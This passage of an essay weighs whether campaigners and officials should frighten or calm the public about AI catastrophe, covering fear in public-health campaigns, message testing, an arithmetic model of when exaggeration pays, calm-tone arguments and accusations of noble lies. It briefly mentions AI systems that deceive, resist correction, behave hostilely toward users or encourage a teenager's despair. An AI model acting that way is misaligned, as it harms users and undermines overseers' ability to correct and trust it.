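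Jonas considered going further, writing that mass deception, like Plato's noble lie, might one day be all politics had left to offer. He had in mind a cheerful lie, with leaders acting out of fear but winning support for austerity by offering hope of a better society. He then wondered whether this underestimated people, and added that "perhaps the grim truth can also inspire". Dinneen reads the passages on deception and tyranny as warnings about what rulers might resort to in an ecological emergency, meant to make people choose restraint while they are still free to. That may be generous to Jonas, who thought a good lie should serve where the truth is too hard to bear. But he hoped it would not come to that, and he did not recommend deception as an ordinary way to campaign.

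Jonas's defence of false alarms is more directly useful to campaigners. He argued that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it is unjust to mock them afterwards because things turned out fairly well: "To have been wrong may be their merit." An editor who included Jonas's chapter *The Heuristics of Fear* in a volume wrote that Jonas hoped to be a "Cassandra in reverse". In Greek myth, Cassandra foretold disasters correctly but nobody believed her. Jonas wanted people to believe his predictions and so make them false.

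But the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show whether a warning was successful or mistaken. To claim the merit Jonas describes, a campaigner needs to have said beforehand what would happen without action, and to identify the action that prevented it. If someone predicts in 2026 that everyone will be dead by 2030 unless AI companies stop, the companies carry on, and everyone is alive in 2031, the prediction was wrong.

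### The public-health defence of fear

Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild, who study the history and ethics of public health, defend the use of fear in actual campaigns. Fairchild, Bayer and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Two Faces of Fear* that people in public health believed from the 1950s through the 1970s that frightening individuals about their behaviour would almost always backfire. After the US Surgeon General's 1964 warning about smoking, health officials relied on statistics and odds, while tobacco companies spent heavily on advertising. Fairchild said in a summary of the research on Newswise that working without emotion "was like trying to put out a fire with a squirt gun". Anti-smoking campaigns turned to guilt and fear, and their images became increasingly graphic over the following decades.

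The defence of fear-based messaging starts from the claim that people's judgement has already been influenced. Smokers have seen attractive advertising, so presenting the odds calmly does not make their choice a neutral one. A picture of a diseased lung can offset the advertising and make a remote percentage feel real. BioEdge's *Does fear change behaviour?* quotes Bayer and Fairchild's conclusion that such campaigns "may in fact enhance autonomous choice". They add that defending the use of fear does not mean defending "outright deception and exaggeration". Their argument requires this limit, because a smoker who believes an inflated risk is no better placed to choose than one who believes the advertisements.

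Chapman (2018), in *Is it unethical to use fear in public health campaigns*, disputes the common objection that campaigns should never upset people. He argues that being challenged is often uncomfortable and sometimes leads people to reflect and change. Respecting smokers does not require leaving them with a comforting image of smoking that tobacco companies invented. He also notes a double standard, since critics complain about fear in campaigns against unhealthy habits but rarely object when campaigners shame drunk drivers or polluters.

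Much of this applies to AI. AI companies advertise too, which may be part of why the public is comfortable with their products. If the danger is real, sparing people discomfort is a poor reason to keep quiet about it.

Smoking, though, differs from AI in three ways. Health officials know roughly how much smoking raises the risk of cancer, so they know how much concern to aim for, whereas informed people disagree too widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe for campaigners to have such a target. Smokers can also protect themselves by quitting. Dolores Albarracín, a psychologist who has reviewed the research on fear appeals, says in Finger Lakes Public Radio's *Scaring People Can Make Them Healthier* (2015) that it makes little sense to send a message that will cause panic if officials have no way to control the threat. An AI campaigner would at least have to offer a credible action along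 with the fear. Finally, a frightening advertisement often helps smokers do something they already want to do for their own good, but campaigners for an AI law ask voters to settle a disputed question on everyone's behalf, including people who would lose from the law.

Bayer and Fairchild don't think effectiveness is enough to justify a campaign, even in health. In the same broadcast piece, Bayer says that shaming overweight people might work, and asks whether anyone would want to do it. He thinks officials should admit that they are making a "moral calculus". He and Fairchild had studied "It's Never Just HIV", a 2010 campaign by New York City's health department that was aimed at young men who have sex with men and used images of bone disease, dementia and anal cancer. Critics said that it portrayed gay men as vessels of disease, while the AIDS activist Larry Kramer called it honest, true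 and scary, "all of which it should be". Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health's *Are Scare Tactics Off the Table for Public Health Campaigns Targeting HIV?* records that the department had first run focus groups and consulted opinion leaders in the affected community, but the campaign still caused a row. In a passage in Healio's *Ineffective HIV fear-based ads may help someday in New York City* (2015), Fairchild and her colleagues list what officials have to weigh besides effectiveness, including stigma, emotional burdens, justice and scientific credibility.

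Their advice during the Covid pandemic is the most relevant to AI. Very many people were dying, new variants were spreading and opponents of public-health measures were using fear themselves, so the premises of the argument from stakes largely held. Fairchild and Bayer nonetheless advised against fear in *In Public Health's Response to Covid, Fear Tactics Are a Misstep* (Undark, 2021). They accepted that the stakes might justify it, but public trust was low and politics was bitter, and they thought people would dismiss frightening messages as more political manipulation. They recommended communicating the science consistently and credibly. If two of the best-known defenders of fear campaigns thought low trust was a good reason to hold back in a pandemic, AI campaigners need to know how much their audience trusts them before they try to frighten it.

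### Leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues agree that reasons alone won't mobilise the public, but they argue that fear of extinction won't either, because of three psychological barriers.

The first barrier is mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the message and holding more tightly to what they already believe. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention and then trigger this defence. The second barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapidly self-improving AI seem unrealistic. The third comes from the self-reference effect, which is that people engage with and remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover.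 Films such as *The Terminator* offer a point of reference, but they also make the danger look like fiction.

The paper's real-world evidence is Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 extinction statement and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search data is volatile and that the other two barriers, like exponential growth bias, are inferences from research on other subjects.

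The third barrier also probably matters more than the first. If people turned away from every reminder of death, they would have turned away from Raine's story. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced the public, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to pictures of Hiroshima and living memories of bombed cities. The atomic scientists who campaigned in the 1940s could draw on the same images. So people can face the idea of mass death if they can picture it.

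There might be other ways to overcome that third barrier. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system in which an AI helps people write a scenario of how a distant policy risk could affect their own lives. It warns that a personal story may distract from the political question, and that participating in the writing reduces the risk of manipulation but does not remove it.

Trippenbach and colleagues prefer to start with what people can already picture. In their survey of five countries, 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs, and 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. In a test of messages on 1,063 Americans, those about jobs and children also did better than those about extinction. The worry about jobs seems to be about more than income. Focus group participants talked about respect and being replaceable, and the paper suggests that less well-off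 people see AI as one more part of a system that doesn't work for them.

The paper recommends beginning with two groups who are unusually likely to vote, sign petitions or protest. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own careers, while "World Guardians" are wealthier and worry about society and future generations. It estimates that there are 20.2 million Tech-Positive Urbanites and 31.2 million World Guardians across the five countries.

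The last step in the argument connects these worries to catastrophic risk. Politicians who hear from angry parents, anxious workers and others at the same time face what the paper calls "policy demand", and may pass laws broader than any single complaint. Separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged in this way into "the environment". The outcry over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later extend all four to catastrophic risks.

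### Whether the rules and the supporters would carry over

Each of the four rules has a narrow version that would satisfy a worried parent and do little about catastrophe.

| Rule | Narrow version after a chatbot scandal | What catastrophic risk would require |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Tests of how a chatbot answers a distressed teenager | Tests for hacking, deception and resistance to correction, before the developer itself uses the system widely |
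| Independent audits | Checks on age limits and content filters | Access to the most capable systems and to records of their training |
| Liability | Compensation for bereaved families | Penalties or compulsory insurance that take effect before a disaster, since nobody could sue after extinction |
| Transparency and whistleblower protection | Public reports on harm to children | Protection for employees who report a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet |

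Whistleblower protection would carry over most easily, because a law need not specify the kind of danger an employee may report. Tests would carry over least easily, because a system that is safe for teenagers could still be able to break into a power company's network. Campaigns about jobs naturally lead to retraining schemes, redundancy pay or limits on automation, most of which don't affect the safety of AI systems.

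Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign about everyday harms may stall at parental controls or content warnings, which could calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity, and that industry might respond by calling it a moral panic. They still insist that mobilising people around these harms is necessary, though not sufficient. Their evidence doesn't establish that it is necessary. More than 100 British parliamentarians backed ControlAI's statement without a mass movement. Their support hasn't produced a law, but neither this direct approach nor mobilising people around everyday harms has yet been shown to be the only way to get one.

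Supporters who join over a narrower concern may not go on to support rules about extinction either. A mother who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots may reasonably leave once chatbots are safe for children. If she then learns that the organisers chose her cause mainly to get rules about extinction, she may feel used, whether or not their silence counts as deception. A campaign's own members could react as harshly as habryka predicted the public would if it found out about hidden beliefs in Washington.

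A coalition that is open about its aims avoids most of these problems. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who are far apart politically, recently endorsed a shared declaration on AI, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank. These allies may not all fear extinction, but they don't need to, because the declaration sets out the policies they are supporting. A campaign about children could be just as open by saying, "We also worry about much larger dangers from AI, and independent testing would help with both." That might put off some parents, but those who stayed would know what they were supporting.

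Campaigners can also choose near-term cases that are evidence for the larger danger. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an online essay, recommends preparing for the next incident in which a real system behaves alarmingly, without becoming "fear-mongers". Its example is Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot whose hostile replies to users drew wide press coverage in 2023, and it credits such incidents with shifting some sceptics. A case like this is already public and frightening, and it bears directly on the second step of the full argument, that developers fail to give AI systems the aims they intend. Job losses don't, because an AI that replaces an accountant is usually doing what its makers wanted. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's despair is closer to the Bing case, and a rule written to find out why it did so is more likely to help against worse failures.

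### What exposure would cost

Many arguments for frightening people include the support a message wins but omit what happens if someone shows that it was exaggerated. Albarracín says in the Finger Lakes Public Radio piece that fear appeals seldom backfire, but that when they do, it may be because the facts are so extreme that people don't believe them and begin to "doubt on the whole enterprise." A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters.

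Suppose an honest message raises support for an AI law by 4 percentage points. A frightening and exaggerated one raises it by 8, but with probability *q* a journalist or an opponent exposes the exaggeration, and support falls by 10 instead. On average, the frightening message does better only if

8(1 − *q*) − 10*q* > 4,

which means that *q* must be below 4/18, or about 0.22. If *q* is 0.1, the frightening message gains 6.2 points on average and beats the honest one comfortably.

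Campaigners usually run more than one campaign. Over five independent campaigns, each with a 10% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If each exposure damaged only its own campaign, the frightening approach would still raise support more on average, by 31 points compared with 20 for the honest one. But people remember who misled them, so suppose instead that a single exposure wipes out the gains from all five campaigns and leaves support 10 points below where it began. The frightening approach then averages 0.59 × 40 − 0.41 × 10, or about 19.5 points, slightly less than the honest one, and *q* has to be just under 0.10 for it to break even.

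The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect these thresholds if each point of support reduces the risk by the same amount, because doubling the value of avoiding extinction then doubles the value of both messages. Large stakes might still outweigh a moral objection to exaggeration, but they don't change whether a method gains or loses support on average.

The case for exaggeration is strongest when there is a deadline. If a law needs 6 more points of support and there will be only one vote, the honest message is sure to fail and the frightening one succeeds with probability 1 − *q*, so the frightening message is the better choice even at *q* = 0.5. This argument depends on knowing that there will be no later chance, which campaigners can rarely know but are often tempted to believe.

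None of this applies to a frightening but accurate message, which contains no exaggeration to expose. Spartz's "murder" title falls between accurate and exaggerated, because the detail was in Anthropic's paper but viewers may have taken it for the main finding. Exaggeration can also harm people who had no part in it, because the public may not distinguish one group that warns about AI from another. If an exposure also took 4 points from each of two honest groups, the break-even value of *q* for a single campaign would fall from 0.22 to about 0.15, though the group deciding whether to exaggerate might still use 0.22.

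## The case for keeping the public calm

Exaggerated warnings lose support when exposed. Advocates of calm also say that alarm can do harm even when the warning is accurate. They include the head of an AI company who thinks the danger is grave, researchers who think the public overrates it, and executives who dismiss it. Because they disagree about the danger, they do not all want the same thing.

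### Calm tone and reassuring content

A doctor can calmly tell a patient that a tumour is probably malignant. Saying that the lump is nothing to worry about goes beyond a calm manner, because it makes a claim about the patient's health. Even if patients think more clearly when they are not frightened, that is no reason to tell them a lump is harmless.

The best-known grave warning in a fairly calm tone is *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. He thinks a competent official might call this the most serious threat to national security in a century, and that AI with comparable abilities could be one or two years away. He wants to "jolt people awake", but he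 also says that the odds are good if people act carefully, and that AI may not advance as fast as he imagines.

His first rule for discussing the risks is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They used language that recalled religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and by 2025–2026 enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions, even though the danger was closer.

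This account of doomerism combines a manner of speaking with a set of conclusions, but the two do not always go together. Someone can argue soberly and with evidence that AI development should stop, or use apocalyptic language to demand modest rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei dismisses anyone who speaks too plainly or sounds too weird, and so narrows the range of actions people will consider. That complaint about the label is fair, but Amodei also answers the pessimists' reasoning, and the strength of his replies does not depend on the pessimists' tone. He says they mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and wrongly assume that an AI system must pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly.

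### Poor policy and the trust of officials

Amodei worries mainly about how alarm affects policy. People tend to fear what is vivid, which is a poor guide to which rules would help. Politicians under pressure want to act quickly, and a hasty law about a fast-changing technology may regulate the wrong thing. Amodei says that even Anthropic, which can revise its voluntary safety rules when it likes, has drawn lines that seemed important beforehand and silly afterwards. A legislature would probably find it even harder to draw the right ones. He thinks the public is right to worry about jobs but misguided about how much water AI uses. Governments could also overreact to the threat of AI-assisted bioterrorism by building an autocratic surveillance state. Amodei therefore favours limited, simple rules for now, and stronger ones if clearer evidence of danger appears.

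This is a good argument for careful drafting, but a calm public may get no rules at all. In polls from late September 2026, most worried Americans wanted independent safety standards and only a minority wanted a halt, which does not suggest that they want reckless laws. But people answering a pollster are not terrified, and they might demand harsher measures after a disaster.

It is also hard to tell in advance which demands are excessive. In January, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was calling for slower development of the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. This was consistent with his earlier statement that stronger evidence could justify stronger action. His change of position is a reason not to treat a large demand as a sign of hysteria, though it doesn't prove that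 earlier campaigners for a slowdown were right.

A related argument for calm is that measured speakers keep officials' trust. A legislator who cannot check a claim about AI has to judge the person making it, and one wild forecast may discredit everything else that person says. Amodei makes a similar point when he says that sensational voices left the issue polarised and gridlocked, but he is writing about politics in general. OliviaJ's second-hand story about a wary congressional office supports the argument more directly, though she gave the story little weight.

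Anthropic's own record shows the limits of a measured approach. Amodei says the company advocated cautious, evidence-based rules both when AI risk was a popular subject and when it was not. American policymakers have nonetheless largely rejected its proposals, including controls on chip exports. He attributes this to the enormous sums to be made from AI. If financial interests can defeat moderate proposals, they may also explain part of the backlash he blames on sensational voices. ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians suggests that officials will listen to a grave message from a calm speaker, though it doesn't show how they would react to a shrill speaker.

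### Hopelessness

An online essay from July 2026 argues that defeatist language about AI stops people from acting. A reader had told its author that nobody makes a new technology safe by ignoring its dangers. The reader added that criticising fear of AI was like telling Native Americans that their fear of European settlers was the problem.

The author accepts that the dangers are real. The essay describes how AI could help people make biological weapons, and how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI to carry out 80–90% of an espionage campaign. It also describes a slower danger, in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because each fears falling behind its rivals. But the author thinks the comparison with Native Americans is wrong, because the settlers' intentions were already fixed, whereas people are still building AI and can change its direction.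 If the public comes to believe it is powerless, public pressure will weaken and governments will do less to oversee AI companies. Pessimism would then help bring about the outcome that pessimists predicted. Amodei similarly calls the belief in inevitable doom "self-fulfilling".

A larger danger can give people less reason to act if their actions would do less to reduce it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the public does nothing and 20% if it campaigns for regulation. Campaigning removes 10 percentage points of risk. If the chance is instead 95% without a campaign and 94% with one, the danger is more than three times as large, but campaigning removes only one point. Someone deciding whether to spend their evenings on a campaign needs to know how much difference it would make, as well as how bad things are.

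The objection applies only to messages that say disaster will come whatever people do. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts the worst possible result from one course of action, but it implies that people can avoid that result by not building the AI. The July essay is also too quick to say that "we" are building AI. A few companies are, and a person with no connection to them may reasonably feel powerless. That person needs a credible way to influence the companies or the government, which encouraging language alone will not provide. The essay offers no evidence that defeatist language reduces activism, so its argument depends on what research on efficacy shows about similar messages.

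Some speakers believe that the chances of a good outcome are poor whatever anyone does. They can say so and still explain which actions they think are most worth trying. If they pretend to be hopeful to keep people active, they are deceiving those people, even if the cause is good.

### The benefits people might miss

Fear may also keep people from technology that would help them. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, mention AI that recognises tumours, detects plant diseases early and predicts the structure of proteins. The losses from refusing such tools would be easy to overlook, because if a hospital delays a scanner over its patients' distrust of AI, nobody can name the people whose cancer the scanner would have caught. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain also worry that people who avoid AI will have no part in shaping it.

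Hilliard and her co-authors explain public fear using existing research and no new data. They think people are more likely to see AI as an existential threat if they know little about it, rarely use it and see mostly negative coverage. Decades of films about hostile machines have made this worse. Someone who fears extinction could support all of the paper's recommendations, which are that developers explain and monitor their systems, that lawmakers enforce rules specific to AI, and that individuals learn about the technology and look for balanced accounts of it.

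Hilliard and colleagues want to reduce both the "actual and perceptual threat" of AI, but one can rise while the other falls. A reassuring leaflet could make people comfortable with a dangerous system, while a frank report of a failed safety test could frighten them and lead to a safer one. Trying to calm people makes sense only if they are more worried than they should be. The paper's main evidence that they are is a pair of 2023 forecasts. AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 3%, and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, put it at 0.38%. The paper concludes that the threat is low. But with about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million. Someone who accepted either figure could be very worried without misunderstanding anything about AI.

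The claim that familiarity calms people is also doubtful. Regular users are more optimistic about AI than non-users, but they may have started using it because they were already optimistic. Fast Company notes that Quinnipiac surveys have found Americans' opinion of AI getting worse even as use rises. And some of the most worried people, such as Geoffrey Hinton, helped invent the technology. The paper's example of "mass hysteria" is an open letter, signed by almost 34,000 people, that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, though signing a letter is an orderly way to express worry.

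Two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for managing AI risks and so benefits when businesses adopt AI with safeguards. They declare no conflict of interest. The Fast Company article makes a more openly commercial case for talking less about danger. In March 2026, 57% of respondents to an NBC poll said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and the article partly blames AI executives who keep reminding customers that their products might ruin lives. It advises them to say more about medical uses without hiding the risks. An unpopular brand is mainly a problem for its owner, unless it leads people to turn down something that would have helped them.

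Speakers can avoid much of this harm by saying which AI they mean, so that listeners don't take a warning about superintelligence as a reason to refuse an AI-assisted cancer scan. Hilliard and colleagues observe that people feel more negative about general-purpose AI than about particular uses such as healthcare. ControlAI makes a similar distinction in its statement, praising specialised AI before warning about superintelligence.

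### The executives who dismissed the September warnings

In September 2026, posts attributed to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei published his call for a slower pace the same month. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, backed him, but Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, objected strongly. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world and that "scaring people is unnecessary". He also called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said companies should put engineering resources into safety and verification.

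On a podcast released on 23 September, Huang rejected Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quotes him as saying that it is "not grounded on science", and notes that Hinton himself calls such estimates a "wild guess". Huang is right that a scientist's estimate is not necessarily scientific. But if the evidence is too weak to support 10%, it is hard to see how it could support Huang's own estimate of 0%, which covers only the years to 2030. Even if he is right about that period, AI could still cause collapse later.

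Huang's best example of the harm alarm can do is that it may discourage young people from going to college, because they expect AI to take the jobs they would train for. This would seriously harm those who could have benefited from a degree. But the harm comes from fear about employment, so it counts more against campaigners who lead with job losses than against those who warn of extinction.

Nvidia supplies the chips for much of the AI industry, and rising demand for AI has helped make it the most valuable company in the world. A slowdown could cost it a great deal. Amodei runs an AI company, so he has a commercial interest too. Financial interest is a good reason to examine closely what the head of either company says, but it does not show which of them is right.

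Other executives opposed a slowdown without saying that the danger was small. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expects companies to make AI safe because users will reject systems that ignore their instructions and because companies are liable for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same. Amazon, which also has a commercial interest in AI, said it did not see a choice between progress and safety. The incentives Zuckerberg describes should work reasonably well for faults that customers notice, but they offer much less protection against a catastrophe that leaves no one able to sue or switch to a competitor.

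### Whether frightened people panic

Many appeals for calm assume that frightened people will panic. Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s and generally report that mass panic is rare. In *Elite Panic*, Schneier quotes Rebecca Solnit, who wrote a book about the communities that form after disasters. She says that cautious research made sociologists such as Charles Fritz and Enrico Quarantelli very confident in ordinary people and deeply critical of institutions. The essay *Scrap the Myth of Panic* likewise describes high morale and solidarity among people caught in a disaster.

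Part of the disagreement is about what counts as panic. Running out of a burning building is sensible, even if the runner is terrified. Panic in the stricter sense is flight that makes matters worse, such as crushing people at one exit while another is open. An official watching from a distance may mistake sensible flight for panic.

Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, observe that people almost always attribute panic to the general public, and examine how it relates to leaders, who may fear that the public will panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. Their examples include their own research on the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States. *Scrap the Myth of Panic* uses their term "elite panic" for a distrust of the public that leads officials to restrict information, as some did early in the Covid pandemic. If rumours then replace the missing information and people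 stop believing official statements, their reaction may seem to confirm that officials were right to distrust them. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and a collection of examples cannot show how often leaders behave this way.

The solidarity that sociologists found after disasters is only weak evidence that a worried public would cooperate over AI. People in a flood can see the water, and they can help by carrying a neighbour's child or sharing a boat. The danger from advanced AI is invisible and disputed, and people can rarely do anything useful about it right away. A political issue can also divide neighbours by party, whereas a flood tends to bring them together.

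Disaster research undermines the claim that the public would panic if it heard the truth, but the better arguments for calm don't depend on panic. Alarmed voters can support a bad law, give up hope or refuse a useful medical tool without panicking. A few people could also commit political violence while almost everyone else stayed calm. The research provides little evidence about whether years of frightening news would lead to good decisions.

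The warning about officials seems to apply better to AI. A fire commander might have a reason to withhold alarming news for the two minutes it takes to open another exit, but a government facing a danger that develops over years has time to explain it, answer questions and correct mistakes. Fear of panic is therefore a much weaker excuse for silence. And if Amodei is right that fear of bioterrorism could produce a surveillance state, frightened officials could build one even if the public stayed calm.

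### Reassurance as a noble lie

Suppose a minister privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She worries that the public would demand foolish laws or despair, so she tells a television interviewer that there is nothing to fear. She has told a noble lie, like a campaigner who knowingly exaggerates the danger for the public's good. Her lie may last longer than the campaigner's, because a reassured listener, unlike a frightened one, has no reason to find out more.

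Huang has not told a noble lie if he believes what he says, and nothing in his public statements shows that he doesn't. Hilliard and her co-authors openly state the forecasts behind their view. An executive who privately expected a catastrophe and denied it to protect the share price would also be lying, but not for the public's benefit, as a noble lie requires.

The minister could also mislead people without saying anything false by speaking only of balancing safety with innovation, as OliviaJ says some advisers do with officials. A calm tone is honest only if the speaker also makes clear how serious the danger is. The minister could say calmly that she thinks there is about a one in five chance of catastrophe, that many experts disagree with her, and that the government is working on rules to reduce the risk.

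## The charge that AI fear is a noble lie or a sales pitch

Critics of AI warnings suspect the people who give them of dishonesty, but their accusations tend to mix three charges. The first is that the speakers privately think the danger is small but exaggerate it because they believe fear will bring good rules, which would be a noble lie. The second is that they exaggerate a danger they privately think is small to make money, which would be a dishonest sales pitch. The third is that they believe their warnings but are wrong.

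Each charge needs its own evidence. To prove a noble lie, a critic would have to show that the speakers don't believe their own warnings, for example with private messages that contradict their public ones, and that they meant to benefit the public. Proving a dishonest sales pitch requires the same evidence of disbelief, along with a commercial purpose. A company's profit from a warning doesn't prove dishonesty, because a sincere warning can be profitable too. A critic who thinks the speakers are sincere but wrong doesn't need evidence of their private beliefs, but has to say which step of the full argument fails. If an executive laughed at the risk of extinction in a leaked email, that would expose the executive as dishonest but leave the risk itself almost as uncertain as before.

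Critics rarely use the words "noble lie" and usually talk about marketing, propaganda or strategy. Perhaps the closest to the noble-lie charge is On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), a blog essay about why Anthropic called its most powerful model Mythos. The ancient Greeks contrasted *logos*, reasoned argument that people can question, with *mythos*, a story that a community accepts without checking. The essay accuses Anthropic of wanting its claims accepted as mythos, but also says that a mythos is "not a lie". Its complaint is that the company asks for trust where it should offer evidence, and that complaint could be fair even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere.

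### Propaganda, strategy and advertising

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng separates sincere warnings from calculated ones. He says he respects the honesty of people who truly fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He cites a large British study in which talk of extinction largely failed, while messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children did better. When someone argues against AI, he asks whether they hold a consistent position or are promoting whatever will sway people at the moment.

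This criticism applies to campaigners like Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages and recommended leading with everyday harms. But such campaigners do think AI is dangerous, so testing messages does not make them liars. Ng believes the public greatly overestimates how much data centres harm the environment. A campaigner who agreed with him but encouraged the misconception anyway would be telling a noble lie, though Ng doesn't name anyone who has done this.

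Ng has a stake in AI's growth because he founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI courses, and runs a fund that builds AI start-ups. He also supports a federal law that would override state limits on AI development. He argues that a single state's bad law could stifle AI across the country and perhaps the world, which is itself an alarming forecast.

Other critics focus on the companies. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, begins with a meeting of cigarette executives in New York in December 1953. The executives decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about a catastrophe that might happen one day. In his view, this makes documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes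 look minor, and makes the companies look like the only ones who can control what they have built.

His evidence is mostly about timing and conduct. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the 2023 extinction statement and moments later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, Kayser-Bril says, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

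Some sincere people would also act this way. An executive can want everyone to pause but refuse to pause alone, just as a government can want a disarmament treaty but refuse to disarm alone. The order of events also doesn't show that talk of extinction weakened the Act. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was a secret plan. He thinks executives more likely saw how powerful the story was and used it, which they could have done while believing it.

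He also observes that the nuclear industry always played down the chance of disaster. That makes the AI companies' behaviour look odd, but it is also a difficulty for his theory, because if admitting to a catastrophic danger were an easy way to escape regulation, the nuclear industry had every reason to try it. AlgorithmWatch also has an interest in what the public pays attention to, since it works on the harms that Kayser-Bril says extinction talk pushes aside. Experiments would have to test whether such talk has that effect.

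Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, places the warnings in a longer commercial tradition. In the 1970s Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer at a rival company, complained that IBM's salespeople spread "fear, uncertainty and doubt" about his products. Kherroubi Garcia sees a new version of this tactic in OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold its text generator GPT-2 over possible misuse, and in Anthropic's handling of Mythos. But IBM wanted customers to fear a rival's product. A company that frightens people about its own product gains only if they conclude that it alone can be trusted to manage that product. Kherroubi Garcia thinks this is the aim, which is plausible, but he offers no evidence of what executives intended.

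A more modest version of the charge needs no such evidence. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars, and that investors will pay such prices only for an extraordinarily powerful technology. An AI that could end civilisation could presumably also do routine work such as answering emails, so the warning makes the technology look valuable to them.

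Serazio is probably right that some investors hear the warnings this way, but ordinary customers may not. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that companies prefer to advertise AI as useful. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports that in August 2026 Altman, of OpenAI, criticised the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses, much as Fast Company had. A message that attracts investors and repels customers might still be profitable, but that is not a safe assumption.

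The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, comes closest to arguing that technology companies are sincere but mistaken about AI's dangers. He says they spent years promoting the idea that exceptionally clever men were building things beyond ordinary understanding, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves" and infer that anything they create must be terribly dangerous. Ball is dismayed at how little journalists questioned the source of these claims. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter said only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that news coverage treats industry insiders as the experts and sends critics to the "sceptics box".

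This objection matters to lay readers, who have to take several steps of the full argument on trust. Someone who trains language models knows a great deal about training but may know no more than anyone else about whether governments would react in time. So Ball has a good case for consulting more kinds of expert.

His case that the fear itself is mistaken is weaker. He traces the fear to *Frankenstein* and to *R.U.R.*, a Czech play of 1920 in which manufactured workers wipe out humanity, but a danger can resemble an old story and still be real. He also objects that artificial general intelligence is an arbitrary idea, because it covers skills that companies can measure and sell but leaves out empathy. The full argument doesn't depend on empathy, and lacking it would not make a machine more reassuring.

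### Whether the argument can be tested

Other critics attack the reasoning directly. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that no observation could refute the case made in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three have a clear interest in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs with AI. Their essay opens by acknowledging critics who say that this work will destroy the world.

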